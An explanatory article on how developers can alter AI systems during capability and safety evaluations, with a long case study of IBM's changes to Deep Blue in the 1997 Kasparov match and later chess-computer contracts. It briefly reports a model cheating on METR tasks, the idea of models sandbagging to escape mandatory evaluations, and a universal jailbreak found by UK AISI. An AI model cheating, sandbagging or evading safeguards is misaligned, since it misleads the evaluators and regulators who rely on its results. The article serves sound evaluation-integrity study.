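# Developer intervention during AI evaluations and the integrity of capability and safety tests

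## What it means to intervene in a test

An AI evaluation is a test that measures some property of an AI system, such as how many programming tasks it completes or how often it refuses to help with a weapon. Companies evaluate their own products, and universities, government institutes and non-profit groups evaluate them too. Buyers use the results to choose between products, while companies and regulators use them to decide whether a system is safe enough to release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluation, which measures or characterises a system, from verification, which checks whether a specific claim is true. Readers of a test report usually need both, because they want a number and some reason to believe that it belongs to the system in question.

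The developer is the organisation that built the system and can change it. The evaluator is the person or body that runs the test, and an outside evaluator is separate from the developer. Unlike a laboratory that crash-tests a car in its own building, an outside evaluator of a commercial AI system often has only remote access to it. The system runs on computers controlled by the developer or a hosting company, and either of them can alter it between one question and the next. An intervention is any act by the developer, after the parties have arranged the test, that changes the system under test, its conditions or the reported result. The term doesn't imply wrongdoing, and it covers both changing a setting to repair a fault and swapping in a stronger model overnight.

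### The system under test

Most of the systems at issue today contain a language model, a program that produces text one fragment (a "token") at a time. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine which token is likely to come next. A checkpoint is a copy of those weights saved at one point in training. A snapshot is a fixed, identifiable version of the model that users or testers receive.

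The system under test is everything that produces the tested behaviour. It includes the model's weights, which do nothing by themselves, as well as the system prompt, harness, safeguards and settings. The system prompt contains standing instructions that set the model's role and limits. The harness is the software around the model that gives it prompts, tools (such as a web browser or a command line), memory and retries. Safeguards are filters, monitors and refusal training meant to prevent harmful use. Settings include the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of tokens, and the amount of reasoning the model may do before it answers.

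People often say "the model" without distinguishing it from the system around it. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found no clear, consistent line between the two. It proposes defining the model as the trained parameters and the architecture that uses them, and the system as the model plus an interface, the configuration and any other components. On this definition, the system prompt and the temperature are outside the model, and a filter is part of the model only if it has trained parameters of its own. A developer could therefore rewrite the instructions, halve the reasoning allowance and truthfully state that the model has not changed.

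For a test, the wider unit is the one to pin down. Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan (2026), in *IB²*, take the term "system under test" from the benchmarking of computer systems and write it as a list of eight components:

S = ⟨m, r, p, e, Ω, T, C, H⟩

Here m is the model and its exact revision, r is the route through which a provider serves it, p is the numerical precision, e is the reasoning effort, Ω is the set of limits on input, output, images and tool calls, T is the set of tools, C is the required output format, and H is the harness. Two systems that differ only in r count as different, and a score for one does not apply to the other.

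Stenstrom and colleagues' own runs show why the list is useful. On the same 128 office tasks, the same weights scored 26.12 when hosted by DeepInfra and 62.25 when hosted by CoreWeave. DeepInfra rejected requests with more than four images, although the test called for up to thirteen. CoreWeave cut answers off at 32,768 tokens while advertising eight times that. Stenstrom and colleagues ran the test once on each host and diagnosed the limits afterwards, so it is unknown how much of the 36-point gap the limits caused. But a ranking by model name alone would not have recorded the hosts or their limits. For safety work, the list also needs a separate entry for safeguards. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) includes them in its description of the tested system, along with the model, reasoning setting, tool access and harness.

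### When, what and who

Consistent practices for evaluating AI "are only beginning to emerge", according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice published by the US standards agency NIST in January 2026. The notice includes draft guidance on setting objectives, running tests and reporting results. A developer can intervene at any of these stages.

Before the test begins, the developer may choose which checkpoint to send, or train it further on tasks like those in the test. Between rounds, it may reprogram the system, as IBM's engineers did between games of their chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 match against Garry Kasparov. During a run, an engineer may supply a hint, or a new filter may go live halfway through the questions. After scoring, the developer can no longer change the answers but can still influence the published result. METR, a non-profit group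 that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, opened its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with a notice that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the text. A developer may also report selectively, testing several versions or runs and publishing only the favourable results.

Interventions also differ in what they change. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026), a survey of systems that produce documents, software and other artefacts, lists what a test protocol has to set: the tasks, the scoring, the configuration of the run and the plan for analysing results. A developer can leave the weights alone and change the test conditions, such as by allowing more retries. It can also compromise the questions, most obviously by training on them, which is why evaluators keep a held-out test set, questions withheld from the developer so that the score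 reflects ability on new cases. Question format can also affect results. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, found that switching otherwise identical items between multiple choice and free answers moved measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points on most of the benchmarks. Because the two formats also needed different scoring methods, the shift reflects the whole measuring procedure and does not show that the models became safer or more dangerous.

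Only the developer intervenes in the strict sense used here, but other actors can also affect a score, and a reader who sees an odd result has to distinguish their effects from the developer's. The operator, who runs or hosts the system during the test, is one such actor. DeepInfra's image limit, for example, was an operator's choice. The evaluator can also affect the score. In the tests described in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), a second AI model acts as the evaluator. It writes the tested model's instructions, can define its tools and invents the results those tools return.

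The system itself can also distort the result. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), METR classified some of GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour as cheating. METR measures how long a human would need for tasks that the system completes half the time. This estimate was 11.3 hours when cheating attempts counted as failures. When they counted as successes, it was more than 270 hours, a figure beyond the range in which METR trusts its test. The difference depended on METR's scoring rule and required no intervention by OpenAI.

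Evaluators have several defences against changes they cannot see. A freeze is a rule that the system may not change between a stated time and the end of the test. A log records what the system does and what people do to it, as it happens. It does not prevent interventions, but it lets others judge them afterwards. Escrow means leaving a copy of the tested system with a neutral party so that others can reproduce the results. After the test, the developer might still make a silent update, a change to the deployed system's behaviour that the developer does not publicly disclose. A chain of custody guards against this by providing a checkable link from the version the evaluator tested to the version in use.

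### Three kinds of claim

How much harm an intervention does depends on what the test is supposed to establish. OpenAI is a developer whose own products outsiders test, but its division of the claims usually based on tests into three groups is still useful.

A capability claim is about the best a system can do. Testing it requires elicitation, which means trying to draw out the system's strongest performance with the harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably have. A comparison claim is that one system outperforms another, so both must be tested with the same tasks, scoring and budget. A safeguard claim is that the protections withstand misuse, so the evaluator needs to test a stated configuration of safeguards against the strongest credible attack. OpenAI leaves open how to test what a system tends to do of its own accord, where the effect of the harness is less well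 understood.

Models with similar abilities can have safeguards of very different strength. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) compared several models on chemistry questions that stood in for dangerous knowledge, then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70 to 75% on the knowledge test, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Because Bowen and colleagues had no access to versions without safeguards, the exercise was a demonstration with stand-in questions, but it shows that neither test can replace the other.

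The same intervention can therefore make a test more useful for one claim and useless for another. If a developer supplies a version that refuses less, testers can better measure its capabilities, because a refused question reveals little about ability, but they learn nothing about the safeguards on the public product. According to the GPT-5.5 system card (the document on tests and risks that accompanies a model), OpenAI gave government testers in the United States and Britain two checkpoints, one representative of the launch version and one with reduced refusals on cyber tasks.

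A larger token budget similarly gives a better estimate of what a system can do but makes its score harder to compare with earlier results. OpenAI cites a test of simulated network attacks by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at 100 million tokens, so even the higher score is only a lower bound. If that score is compared with an older system's result at 10 million tokens, part of the apparent progress comes from the larger budget. A custom harness creates the same problem, and people disagree about how much such help a fair test should allow.

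*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that using the same procedure for every model is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid measurement. In Gringras's study, one harness split each task into pieces for separate model calls, which dropped the multiple-choice options from most of the calls. On the same questions about sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, this harness lowered the measured safety of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Meta's Llama 4 by 18.8. An evaluator who used it on both models for fairness would have learned little about which was more sycophantic.

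A developer may also repair a filter in the middle of a safeguard test. The measured failure rate then mixes results from two systems and doesn't accurately describe either. But the repair also closes a hole that attackers could use, and finding such holes is a large part of why people test safeguards. Leaving a live product vulnerable to protect the measurement would do more harm than good, so the sensible course is to let the repair go ahead and start a new measurement.

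### What the developer stands to gain

Developers want high scores in capability contests. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reviews literature describing how companies use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, to attract customers and investors and to show their models beating competitors. In an economic argument about test design, *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) adds that firms have more reason to influence a benchmark when more depends on its scores and when it is easier to influence.

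A developer often has reason to want a low score on tests for dangerous abilities. OpenAI treats GPT-5.5 as "High" in biological and chemical capability, and under its own rules that rating activates additional safeguards, which take work to build and can block legitimate customers. Regulators also attach consequences to such thresholds. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) warns that a model that hid its abilities could escape mandatory evaluations and limits on deployment. This would be "sandbagging", deliberate underperformance by the model, but a company escapes the same burdens if its model scores low for any other reason. However, a strong result in cybersecurity also advertises the product to defenders who might buy it, and developers want good results on tests of their safeguards.

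Inflating a score takes deliberate action, such as tuning the model, picking the best run or leaking the questions, whereas a low score on a dangerous ability can result simply from a lack of effort, with a plain harness, a small budget and refusals left in place. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* accuses the leading companies of under-eliciting their models and so underestimating them. It also complains that outsiders get too little information to tell how badly, which makes its own accusation hard to quantify. A ban on tampering would not prevent under-elicitation, since it involves no tampering.

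Brundage and colleagues describe a structural conflict of interest in which the people who judge whether a system is safe work for a company that is also racing to release it. Safety teams can come under pressure to narrow their scope or sign off early. Outside evaluators are only partly independent, because developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that rely on non-public information. These pressures are a reason to ask for records that would show whether a developer distorted a result, without anyone having to guess at motives. They don't prove that any particular developer has done so.

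### A test on Monday, a report on Friday

In a hypothetical case, an outside evaluator runs three tests on a chatbot on Monday. With the filter off, the model answers 71 of 100 hard chemistry questions. With the filter on, the system scores 64 on a general test where a rival scores 60, and it complies with 18 of 200 harmful requests. The evaluator passes the 18 failures to the developer, which tightens the filter on Wednesday without changing the weights. The report appears on Friday.

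| Sentence in the report | Standing on Friday | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "With the filter off, the model answered 71 of 100 chemistry questions." | True | The filter played no part, and the weights are the same. |
| "On Monday the system complied with 18 of 200 harmful requests." | True | It is a dated fact about Monday's system. |
| "The system complies with 9% of harmful requests." | Unsupported | Nobody has measured the new filter. |
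| "The new filter blocks the 18 requests that succeeded on Monday." | True if someone reran them | The developer adjusted the filter to those very requests. |
| "The safeguards now hold." | Unsupported | Attackers will write requests that are not among the 18. |
| "The system outscores its rival, 64 to 60." | Unsupported | A stricter filter may also block harmless questions and lower the 64. |
| "This is the system that customers use today." | False | Customers have had a different filter since Wednesday. |

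The capability result still holds because the developer changed something outside the system that produced it. The comparison and the failure rate are still accurate only if they are stated in the past tense, with a date and a version. If the developer had adjusted the weights on Wednesday instead, the chemistry sentence would also have needed the past tense, a date and a version.

Two days is a realistic interval. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep adjusting models and the software around them. Something close to the invented case happened with GPT-5.5 in spring 2026. UK AISI's experts took six hours to develop a "universal jailbreak", a single attack that got past the cyber safeguards on every malicious query OpenAI had provided. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the system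 card discloses that UK AISI could not verify the final configuration because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration fault. The card also reports that the final launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from a separate set of outside attack campaigns. That result supports the same kind of claim as the fourth sentence in the table, because it covers attacks that OpenAI already knew about when it settled the configuration.

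## Deep Blue against Kasparov, 1997

In May 1997 Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, played a six-game match in New York against IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue. He had beaten an earlier version 4–2 in Philadelphia the year before. This time he won the first game, lost the second, drew the next three and lost the last, so Deep Blue won 3½–2½. IBM announced that a reigning champion had lost a match to a computer under tournament conditions for the first time. Kasparov suggested that people had helped the machine. IBM's team had worked on it between games, as the rules allowed, and outsiders had little way to tell permitted help from forbidden.

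Deep Blue chose its moves by searching through possible moves and replies, then using an evaluation function to score each resulting position, roughly in pawns. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, who all helped build the machine, list the complexity of this function among the reasons for its success in *Deep Blue* (2001). They also list a strong emphasis on search extensions, which follow some lines deeper than others. Murray Campbell later said in Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue* that the 1997 version examined 100 to 200 million positions a second. It looked six to eight moves ahead for each side, and 20 or more in some lines. Anything beyond that limit, which programmers call the horizon, had no effect on its choice.

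### What IBM could change

The 20 match rules survive in a copy that Yergin posted to a computer-chess forum (*A Blast from the past*, 2005). *DB Tweaking Between Games* (Gherrity, 1997), a message written two days after the match, also quotes the most important one, rule 13, from IBM's website. That rule let IBM replace any of the hardware or software during play, as long as it was not Kasparov's turn to move and any work in the playing hall was absolutely necessary. After a technical fault, the IBM operator at the board could consult anyone he chose. He could also offer a draw or resign without consulting the machine.

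The operator's job was to play the move that Deep Blue had chosen, so a move from a grandmaster in the control room would have broken the rules, although they don't state this explicitly. Such help was hard to rule out because IBM could change the software during a game. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, supplied an arbiter and an appeals board to monitor the playing hall and the other rooms in use. In *Kasparov On Facing Deep Blue*, an interview with the chess journalist Peter Doggers 27 years later, Kasparov recalled that the computer scientist Ken Thompson had also kept watch. But Kasparov said that the machine crashed more than once, and that even an expert like Thompson could do nothing about what happened before it was running again.

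None of the 20 rules covers changes between games. Joel Benjamin, the grandmaster who worked full-time on Deep Blue from August 1996, later confirmed that the team had made some. In a signed reader comment under Silver's *Deep Blue's cheating move* (2015), he wrote that the rules allowed this, "just as people are allowed to do", and that he didn't think the team had changed the values of the pieces. According to The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov*, IBM said its staff intervened only to fix bugs found during play and did not adapt the program to Kasparov's style. The encyclopedia article *Deep Blue (chess computer)* describes one such bug, which led to a seemingly random move near the end of game 1 that Kasparov mistook for superior intelligence.

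Kasparov's camp suspected a larger change. Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich write in *A new era* that IBM had "apparently" modified the scoring parameters between the first two games. They inferred this from the machine's moves, which had suddenly become so good at stifling its opponent's play. But neither Benjamin nor IBM gave a list of changes that would refute them, and a repair to the evaluation function could itself have changed how the machine played.

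The freedom to make changes mattered because, as Gherrity recalled, the team had said in 1996 that it could not adjust the program between games. Kasparov lost the first game of that match, but he found the machine's weaknesses and was beating it easily by the end. In 1997 he again thought he saw weaknesses, but they seemed to be gone by the next game. Gherrity asked IBM to disclose whether its staff had removed them, since Deep Blue could not learn by itself and people would have been learning for it.

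Benjamin had a fair answer, because Kasparov also had advisers and could change his plans overnight. On that view, the match tested the machine together with its team, and work between games was ordinary preparation. According to EBSCO's *Deep Blue Beats Kasparov in Chess*, Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the chess chip, similarly thought the real contest was between one outstanding man and the men who had programmed the machine. Gherrity had already reached the same conclusion but meant it as a criticism, since IBM and the press were reporting a victory for a machine.

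### The move that looked human

Deep Blue played White in game 2. By move 35 it had a large advantage in space, and Kasparov had left two pawns as bait, which White's queen could win by moving to b6. According to the grandmaster John Nunn, whose notes Silver reprints, Black could then advance a pawn to e4, bring his queen into play and develop real counterplay. Most chess programs of the time would have taken the pawns. Deep Blue first exchanged a pair of pawns and then played 37.Be4, a bishop move that blocked the advance.

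Kasparov was astonished. The machine had played like an ordinary computer the day before, and now it had apparently refused material because of a long-term danger. It had also paused for an unusually long time. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, an account by the computer scientists Schaeffer and Plaat, puts the pause before 37.Be4 at roughly 15 minutes, against a normal allotment of three. Kasparov remembered 14. Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich also report 15 minutes but place the pause before move 35.

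The end of the game made Kasparov more suspicious. He resigned after White's 45th move, and chess players on the internet soon found that he could have drawn. In the analysis printed by The Independent, Black moves his queen to e3, lets White capture a bishop and then moves a rook to e8, after which he can force a draw. The main line ends in perpetual check, a series of checks that the other side cannot escape. Kasparov's team told him over lunch the next day. He later said that he would have tried the queen move against a human but had assumed that a computer could not have overlooked the reply. Deep Blue had found the subtle move 37.Be4 but had apparently missed an "easy" draw. After game 3, Kasparov suggested in public that human players might have been making some of its moves.

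The draw was later disputed. In the forum thread *Kasparov-Deep Thought 1997 (second game)*, a reader reports that Kasparov's 2017 book, *Deep Thinking*, calls the final position lost. Another participant answers that the queen move does draw, even though chess programs at first give White a big advantage.

Schaeffer and Plaat saw no mystery in Deep Blue finding 37.Be4 but missing the perpetual check. The program initially ranked the queen move to b6 highest, but as the search went deeper that move "failed low", meaning that its score fell below the expected value. The top-ranked line then changed several times, which accounts for the long pause. The program eventually found that 37.Be4 kept its gains without giving Kasparov compensation. It could search deeply enough to find all of this, but the perpetual check was a few moves beyond its horizon. Doggers mentions that Hsu's book instead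 attributes the missed draw to a bug, but on either explanation the machine made the error itself.

This account did not satisfy Kasparov. He recalled IBM's team telling him it was "too dangerous" to take the pawns, which he called a human evaluation. If the machine was declining two or three pawns, he wanted to see the line of play in which taking them lost more than they were worth, and he says IBM never showed it to him. His request was reasonable, but an evaluation function can assign a numerical value to danger, and grandmasters had spent months helping IBM do that.

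One of their lessons bears directly on game 2. In the New York Times article *What Deep Blue Learned From Grandmasters* (1997), Benjamin said the machine used to exchange pawns too early whenever this would open a file, one of the board's eight columns, for a rook. The team taught it to value a rook behind the pawns even while the file was closed. The game's moves, reproduced in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*, fit this closely. Both white rooks stood behind the a-pawn by move 25, and the exchange that opened the file came only at move 36. The play reflected human judgement, but Benjamin and his colleagues could have added it legitimately before the match.

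Comparisons with other programs give weaker evidence. Frederic Friedel, Kasparov's computer adviser, said that the commercial program Fritz reproduced 80% of Deep Blue's moves within a minute or so and most of the rest after six to eight hours. It never found about 1% of them. Fritz was a thousand times less powerful, so better hardware and chess knowledge could explain those few moves as easily as human help could. Silver tried three leading programs of 2015, and all of them chose Deep Blue's 36th move. The line he prints continues with 37.Be4. His analysis shows that a program can choose these moves but, as several readers replied, it cannot establish that the 1997 machine found them unaided.

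### The logs

Deep Blue's logs, which recorded its calculations, were better evidence. Kasparov asked for printouts but did not get them during the match. In a *Time* article of 26 May 1997, which Schaeffer and Plaat quote, he complained that he had still not received "the complete printouts". Benjamin, however, says that Kasparov saw the logs immediately after the match and that IBM gave Benjamin copies that year. Both accounts could be true if Kasparov saw only part of the record. Benjamin attributed IBM's slowness to indifference, saying that nobody cared about the logs "other than a bunch of conspiracy theorists".

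IBM published the logs online only after retiring the machine, according to The Conversation. The exact date is uncertain. A reader commenting in 2005 on the chessgames.com page *Deep Blue (computer)* dated it to around 2000, and the Chessprogramming wiki lists a forum post of the game 2 log from June 2003. Kasparov's accusation had therefore circulated for years before most people could check it.

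Silver (2014), in *Komodo 8*, prints extracts from Deep Blue's log for games 3 and 4. At each depth of search, the log lists the moves under consideration, their scores, the time used and the predicted line of play. On move 16 of game 3, Deep Blue's top-ranked move changed several times before its search time ran out and it moved its king to the corner, which commentators criticised as planless. A more impressive entry concerns a position in game 4 that never arose. Nunn believed in 1998 that Kasparov had missed a win there, but Deep Blue's log already contained the defence that the program Komodo found in 2014.

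These extracts, including their bad ideas, look like the work of a machine. The most direct evidence against human help is Benjamin's statement that every move in the logs was the program's preferred choice just before it played the move. However, IBM made the logs, kept them and decided when to release them. One of Silver's readers objected that the company could have edited them first. That objection shows only that a forgery was possible. But no neutral party had copied the logs on the day, and IBM dismantled the machine, so nobody could run the disputed position through it again. The logs also record what the program calculated during games, so they cannot settle what the team changed between games.

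### The opening book in game 6

A second accusation concerned Deep Blue's opening book, a store of prepared moves that a chess program can play without calculating. With the match level, Kasparov began game 6 with the Caro-Kann Defence, an opening he rarely used, and on move 7 pushed a pawn to h6. Deep Blue gave up a knight on e6 for a strong attack, and Kasparov resigned after 19 moves. The pawn move was a known mistake, and The Spectator (1997) pointed out that a reference book Kasparov had co-written in 1989 condemned it.

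Schaeffer and Plaat thought Kasparov had played two moves in the wrong order. Kasparov later said he had known about the sacrifice but expected the machine to retreat, because computers did not give up a piece without a concrete gain in sight. *Deep Blue versus Kasparov, 1997, Game 6* attributes a similar explanation to Hsu. If this explanation is right, Kasparov was relying on a guess about the contents of a file he could not inspect.

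Kasparov's suspicion rests on a remark by Miguel Illescas, a Spanish grandmaster on IBM's team. Cape Argus (2024) quotes Illescas as saying that the team had told Deep Blue that morning to take on e6 if Kasparov played h6. Kasparov had never played the position as Black, and he asked why anyone would prepare for it that day without foreknowledge. He also cited Illescas's story that IBM had replaced the guard by Kasparov's rest room with someone who understood Russian and could follow his conversations with his assistant, Yury Dokhoian.

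Hsu and Benjamin both say that the sacrifice had been in the opening book for weeks. When Doggers emailed Illescas about the contradiction, Illescas deferred to Benjamin, who "knew better" about the opening. The team also didn't need a spy to think of the move, because it was known theory, Kasparov had played the white side of it himself, and he had started game 4 with the same first move as in game 6. Three other grandmasters had joined Benjamin before the match to work on openings.

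The rules allowed new entries in the opening book even that morning, so adding one would have been misconduct only if it relied on eavesdropping. The only evidence of eavesdropping is one man's story about a guard, and he backed down on the other half of the accusation. With a dated copy of the opening book, the arbiter could have checked within minutes whether the entry was new. The book did not win the game by itself. According to Cape Argus, Deep Blue had left it by move 11, when Kasparov could still have reached a difficult but playable position and instead made his decisive error.

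### Opponent, sponsor and paymaster

Kasparov had a stronger complaint about who ran the match. Schaeffer and Plaat did not question the officials' integrity, but they observe that IBM, as both Kasparov's opponent and the sponsor, paid all the supposedly impartial people involved. IBM had a large stake in the outcome, and it estimated that the match brought it $500 million worth of free publicity.

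Kasparov wrote in *Time* that he had accepted the conditions and that the fault was his. Schaeffer and Plaat add that IBM's double role had not bothered him in 1996, when he won. This casts doubt on his motives more than on his complaint, because a conflict of interest exists regardless of who notices it or when.

The 1996 and 1997 matches were also less alike than this reply implies. Kasparov says that IBM was not the organiser in 1996, and IBM's summary of that year's *Rules* lists the match as held under the auspices of the international computer chess association. The summary includes much the same clause on replacing software during play as the 1997 rules. It also requires the operator to give the arbiter a "computer printout of the game", which may have meant only the list of moves, within an hour of each game. The 1997 rules have no such requirement.

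Kasparov had tried to protect himself in the 1997 contract by securing access to Deep Blue's earlier games. He told Doggers that the fine print limited this to games from official competitions, and that there were none. A smaller version of the machine had, however, played public exhibitions. IBM, meanwhile, could study games from his whole career. Kasparov called his failure to read the contract closely "very stupid".

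### The rematch demands

In *Time*, Kasparov challenged IBM to ten games over 20 days, with a rest day after each, and offered to let the winner take all the money. He wanted an independent organiser instead of IBM, and he wanted to see in advance the logs of ten Deep Blue games, played against a neutral player or another computer with his representative present. He could have learned from the logs how the machine normally played and calculated, and his representative could have vouched that they were genuine. The logs alone would not have stopped IBM from changing the program afterwards.

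IBM declined a rematch, which would have been a chance to clear up the doubts while the machine still existed. Campbell said the team had achieved its goal of beating the champion and wanted to move on to other research. Hsu felt an obligation to Kasparov and tried to arrange a match himself. The newspaper column *Awaiting foreign flavours* (2000) reports that he left IBM, bought the rights to the chess chip and approached Kasparov's agent in late 1999 about a match against Deep Blue's successor. After a long exchange, the agent wrote that Kasparov did not want "to be involved in any way". ChessBase's *Man vs Computer* records that Kasparov got stricter terms against another program in 2003, when the operator had to give the arbiter the log straight after each game.

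Nothing in the record shows that a person chose a move for Deep Blue. The long pause and the missed draw both have ordinary technical explanations, which the published logs support. Cheating remains possible only because IBM controlled nearly all the evidence against it, and that control is a poor reason to believe IBM cheated.

The permitted changes also harmed Kasparov, because his best information about his opponent came from the games he had just played, and after each one he could not know how much of it still applied. Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich wrote of game 2 that "we could now never be sure which Deep Blue" they would face. If Deep Blue's team had given the arbiter a short list of repairs before each game, Kasparov's team would have known whether the machine had changed or had merely played better. Without one, they had to guess why it had suddenly improved, and they could not easily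 tell a legitimate adjustment from secret help by a grandmaster.

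## Match rules for chess computers, 2002 to 2006

Three later matches between leading players and chess programs had contracts that specified in far more detail what the machine's team could do. In October 2002 Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken the world title from Kasparov two years earlier, drew 4–4 with Deep Fritz in Bahrain. Kasparov drew 3–3 with an Israeli program, Deep Junior, in New York in early 2003. Kramnik then lost 4–2 to a newer version of Deep Fritz in Bonn in late 2006 (FIDE, *World Chess Champion Vladimir Kramnik vs. Deep Fritz*, 2006). Deep Blue had depended on custom chips, but Deep Fritz and Deep Junior ran on computers that anyone could buy, so their developers could hand over a working copy.

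The Bahrain organisers wrote their terms with Kasparov's 1997 match against IBM's computer in mind. In *Brains in Bahrain*, their match director, Keene (2001), considered IBM's conduct legitimate under the rules of the time. But he objected that the program was changed after every game, that Kasparov had seen no games by the current version, and that he could not adjourn a long game to rest. The later contracts dealt with the first two complaints in different ways.

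| | Kramnik–Deep Fritz, 2002 | Kasparov–Deep Junior, 2003 | Kramnik–Deep Fritz, 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to the program | None after the freeze | Any, between games | Only "bug fixes" after 1 October |
| Changes to the opening book | Small additions and new preferences | Any, between games | Small additions and new preferences, which the arbiter entered |
| Opponent's advance copy | Final version | Version about six months old | Final version |
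| Checks on the program | Arbiter's test positions | Declared settings; logs and program copy after each game | Replay of the opening, printout, right to copy the program |

### The freeze and the advance copy

Fritz's programmer, Frans Morsch, had to freeze his code "several months" before the 2002 match, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Do not pass Go* (2002). Kramnik received a copy to practise against. The Chessprogramming wiki gives the same interval in nearly the same words, so it may not be an independent source. In *Chess*, a newspaper column announcing the match, Pein also wrote that Kramnik could study the program for "a few months".

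The organisers gave a shorter timetable in their answers to ten questions from Kasparov's website. Laight (2001) reposted the answers on 11 September 2001 in *BrainsinBahrain website replies to Kasparovchess website questions*. The match was then due to begin in October. Kramnik's assistant, Miguel Illescas, who had worked for IBM in 1997, had been sent a first copy in early August, and the final version was to follow in the week of Laight's post. Kramnik would therefore have had some version for about two months, but the final one for only about a month.

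After the attacks of 11 September, the organisers postponed the match by a year. Morsch told the Dutch magazine Computable that the delay had let his team develop a new version with more chess knowledge. It was better at recognising attacks on the king and distinguished 75 types of pawn structure, so the copy from 2001 was out of date. ChessBase's *Searching for Vladimir Kramnik*, a report from his training camp before the match, says Kramnik had both the final version and the eight-processor machine it would run on. This is the firmest evidence for 2002. A freeze of several months is possible, but none of the statements supporting it includes a delivery date.

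The age of the copy mattered because a player with an old copy could prepare against weaknesses the developer had since fixed. Kramnik said in ChessBase's *Mig talks to Kramnik* that many of the ideas he had looked at in preparation "simply didn't work" and that the program's positional improvement had shocked him.

The New York contract let the Junior team change anything between games. In return, Kasparov received a working copy of an older version of the program. Under the rules ChessBase published, the copy had to be the version from Junior's latest official competition or from six months before the match, whichever was more recent. The second option closed the loophole in Kasparov's 1997 contract, which had covered only games from official competitions.

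Developers had a reason to stay out of such competitions. Time (2002) reported that Fritz's makers had skipped that year's computer championship to keep the program hidden from Kramnik. The Mail & Guardian instead reported that Morsch had entered the program under the name Quest. In either case, a rule tied only to official appearances would have rewarded developers for hiding their programs.

Junior's team used its freedom to make changes. Shay Bushinsky, one of its two programmers, said in ChessBase's *Kasparov knows more about Deep Junior than we do* (2003) that after losing the first game they felt "everything needed to be changed". He gave the example of move 22 in game 2, where Junior had pushed a pawn to b4. The team then made changes that had the side effect of making the program prefer a knight move there. Bushinsky admitted that changing a program with so little time for testing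 was dangerous, and that the team sometimes discovered only during a game that a change had not worked well. Kasparov could learn Junior's general habits from his copy of the program, but not which of them the team had altered overnight.

### The exception for "obvious positional errors"

The 2006 contract restored the freeze on changes to the program and set a date for it. Under ChessPro's *Match Rules*, Kramnik and the arbiter were to receive the final match version by 1 October, eight weeks before the first game. After that, ChessBase, the German company that sold Fritz, could make only bug fixes. It had to give Kramnik and the arbiter written notice of each fix, which Kasparov had not received in 1997, and demonstrate the fix's effect on a test position.

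However, the contract's examples of bugs included "obvious positional errors" as well as crashes. A positional error is a misjudgement of a lasting feature, such as a weak pawn or an exposed king, and correcting it usually means changing how the program evaluates positions. This is hard to do without adding positional knowledge, which the next sentence of the contract prohibited. ChessBase also guaranteed that later changes would not affect Fritz's general style or tactical strength and that the code would remain "practically unchanged", but the contract did not define how much change that allowed.

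The demonstration on a test position was a weak safeguard against misuse of this exception. It could show that a repair worked in the position ChessBase had chosen, but not what else the repair had changed. Junior's knight move was a by-product of other changes, and Fritz's programmers could have caused similar side effects unintentionally. The contract also set no minimum time between a notice and the next game, so a notice on the morning of a game would have met its terms but left Kramnik no time to study the change.

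A separate clause gave Kramnik better protection. At any stage of the match, his team could copy the exact playing program from the tournament machine under the arbiter's supervision and compare it with the October version on positions they chose. His team had to do much of the checking, but they did not have to rely on ChessBase's description of a repair.

### What the opening book could still change

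Although the program was frozen, the Bahrain organisers allowed ChessBase to add up to ten ply (five moves by each player) to its opening book between games. The team could also change the weightings, the numbers that determine which stored moves the program prefers. The organisers called the permitted additions "an insignificant percentage" of the book.

Small changes to an opening book can still lead to a very different game. Kramnik led 3–1 halfway through the Bahrain match, after exchanging queens early and outplaying Fritz in the resulting simplified positions. Morsch complained that Kramnik kept getting the positions he wanted. During the two rest days that followed, Morsch and his colleagues gave the program what ChessBase called "expert opening coaching". Fritz kept the queens on the board in the next two games and won both.

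Kohlmeyer (2022), a journalist who was in Bahrain, wrote in *20 years ago* that the team had "better programmed" Fritz during the break. If he meant the engine, the part of the program that calculates moves, this would have broken the freeze. But the difference he described was that queens were not exchanged early, which a new choice of openings could explain. The new openings were not the only reason for the comeback. Kramnik was tired, blundered a piece in game 5 and resigned game 6 in a position he could still have defended. Even so, he praised the other side's preparation for the final games and told ChessBase that its safe strategy had given him no real chance.

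Junior's book had no comparable limits. Bushinsky described the changes by Boris Alterman, the team's grandmaster, as "massive", and said that Alterman worked on new variations throughout the match. After each update, the programmers had to find out how the new book worked with their own changes to the engine. Unlimited access was a risk for the developers too, because an untested combination of book and engine could fail during a game.

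For 2006, the contract kept the allowance of ten ply but restricted additions to the opening variation of the most recent game. It also made the arbiter responsible for entering changes. ChessBase had to give him its additions and new weightings in confidence, and he entered them before the game with help from a member of the Fritz team.

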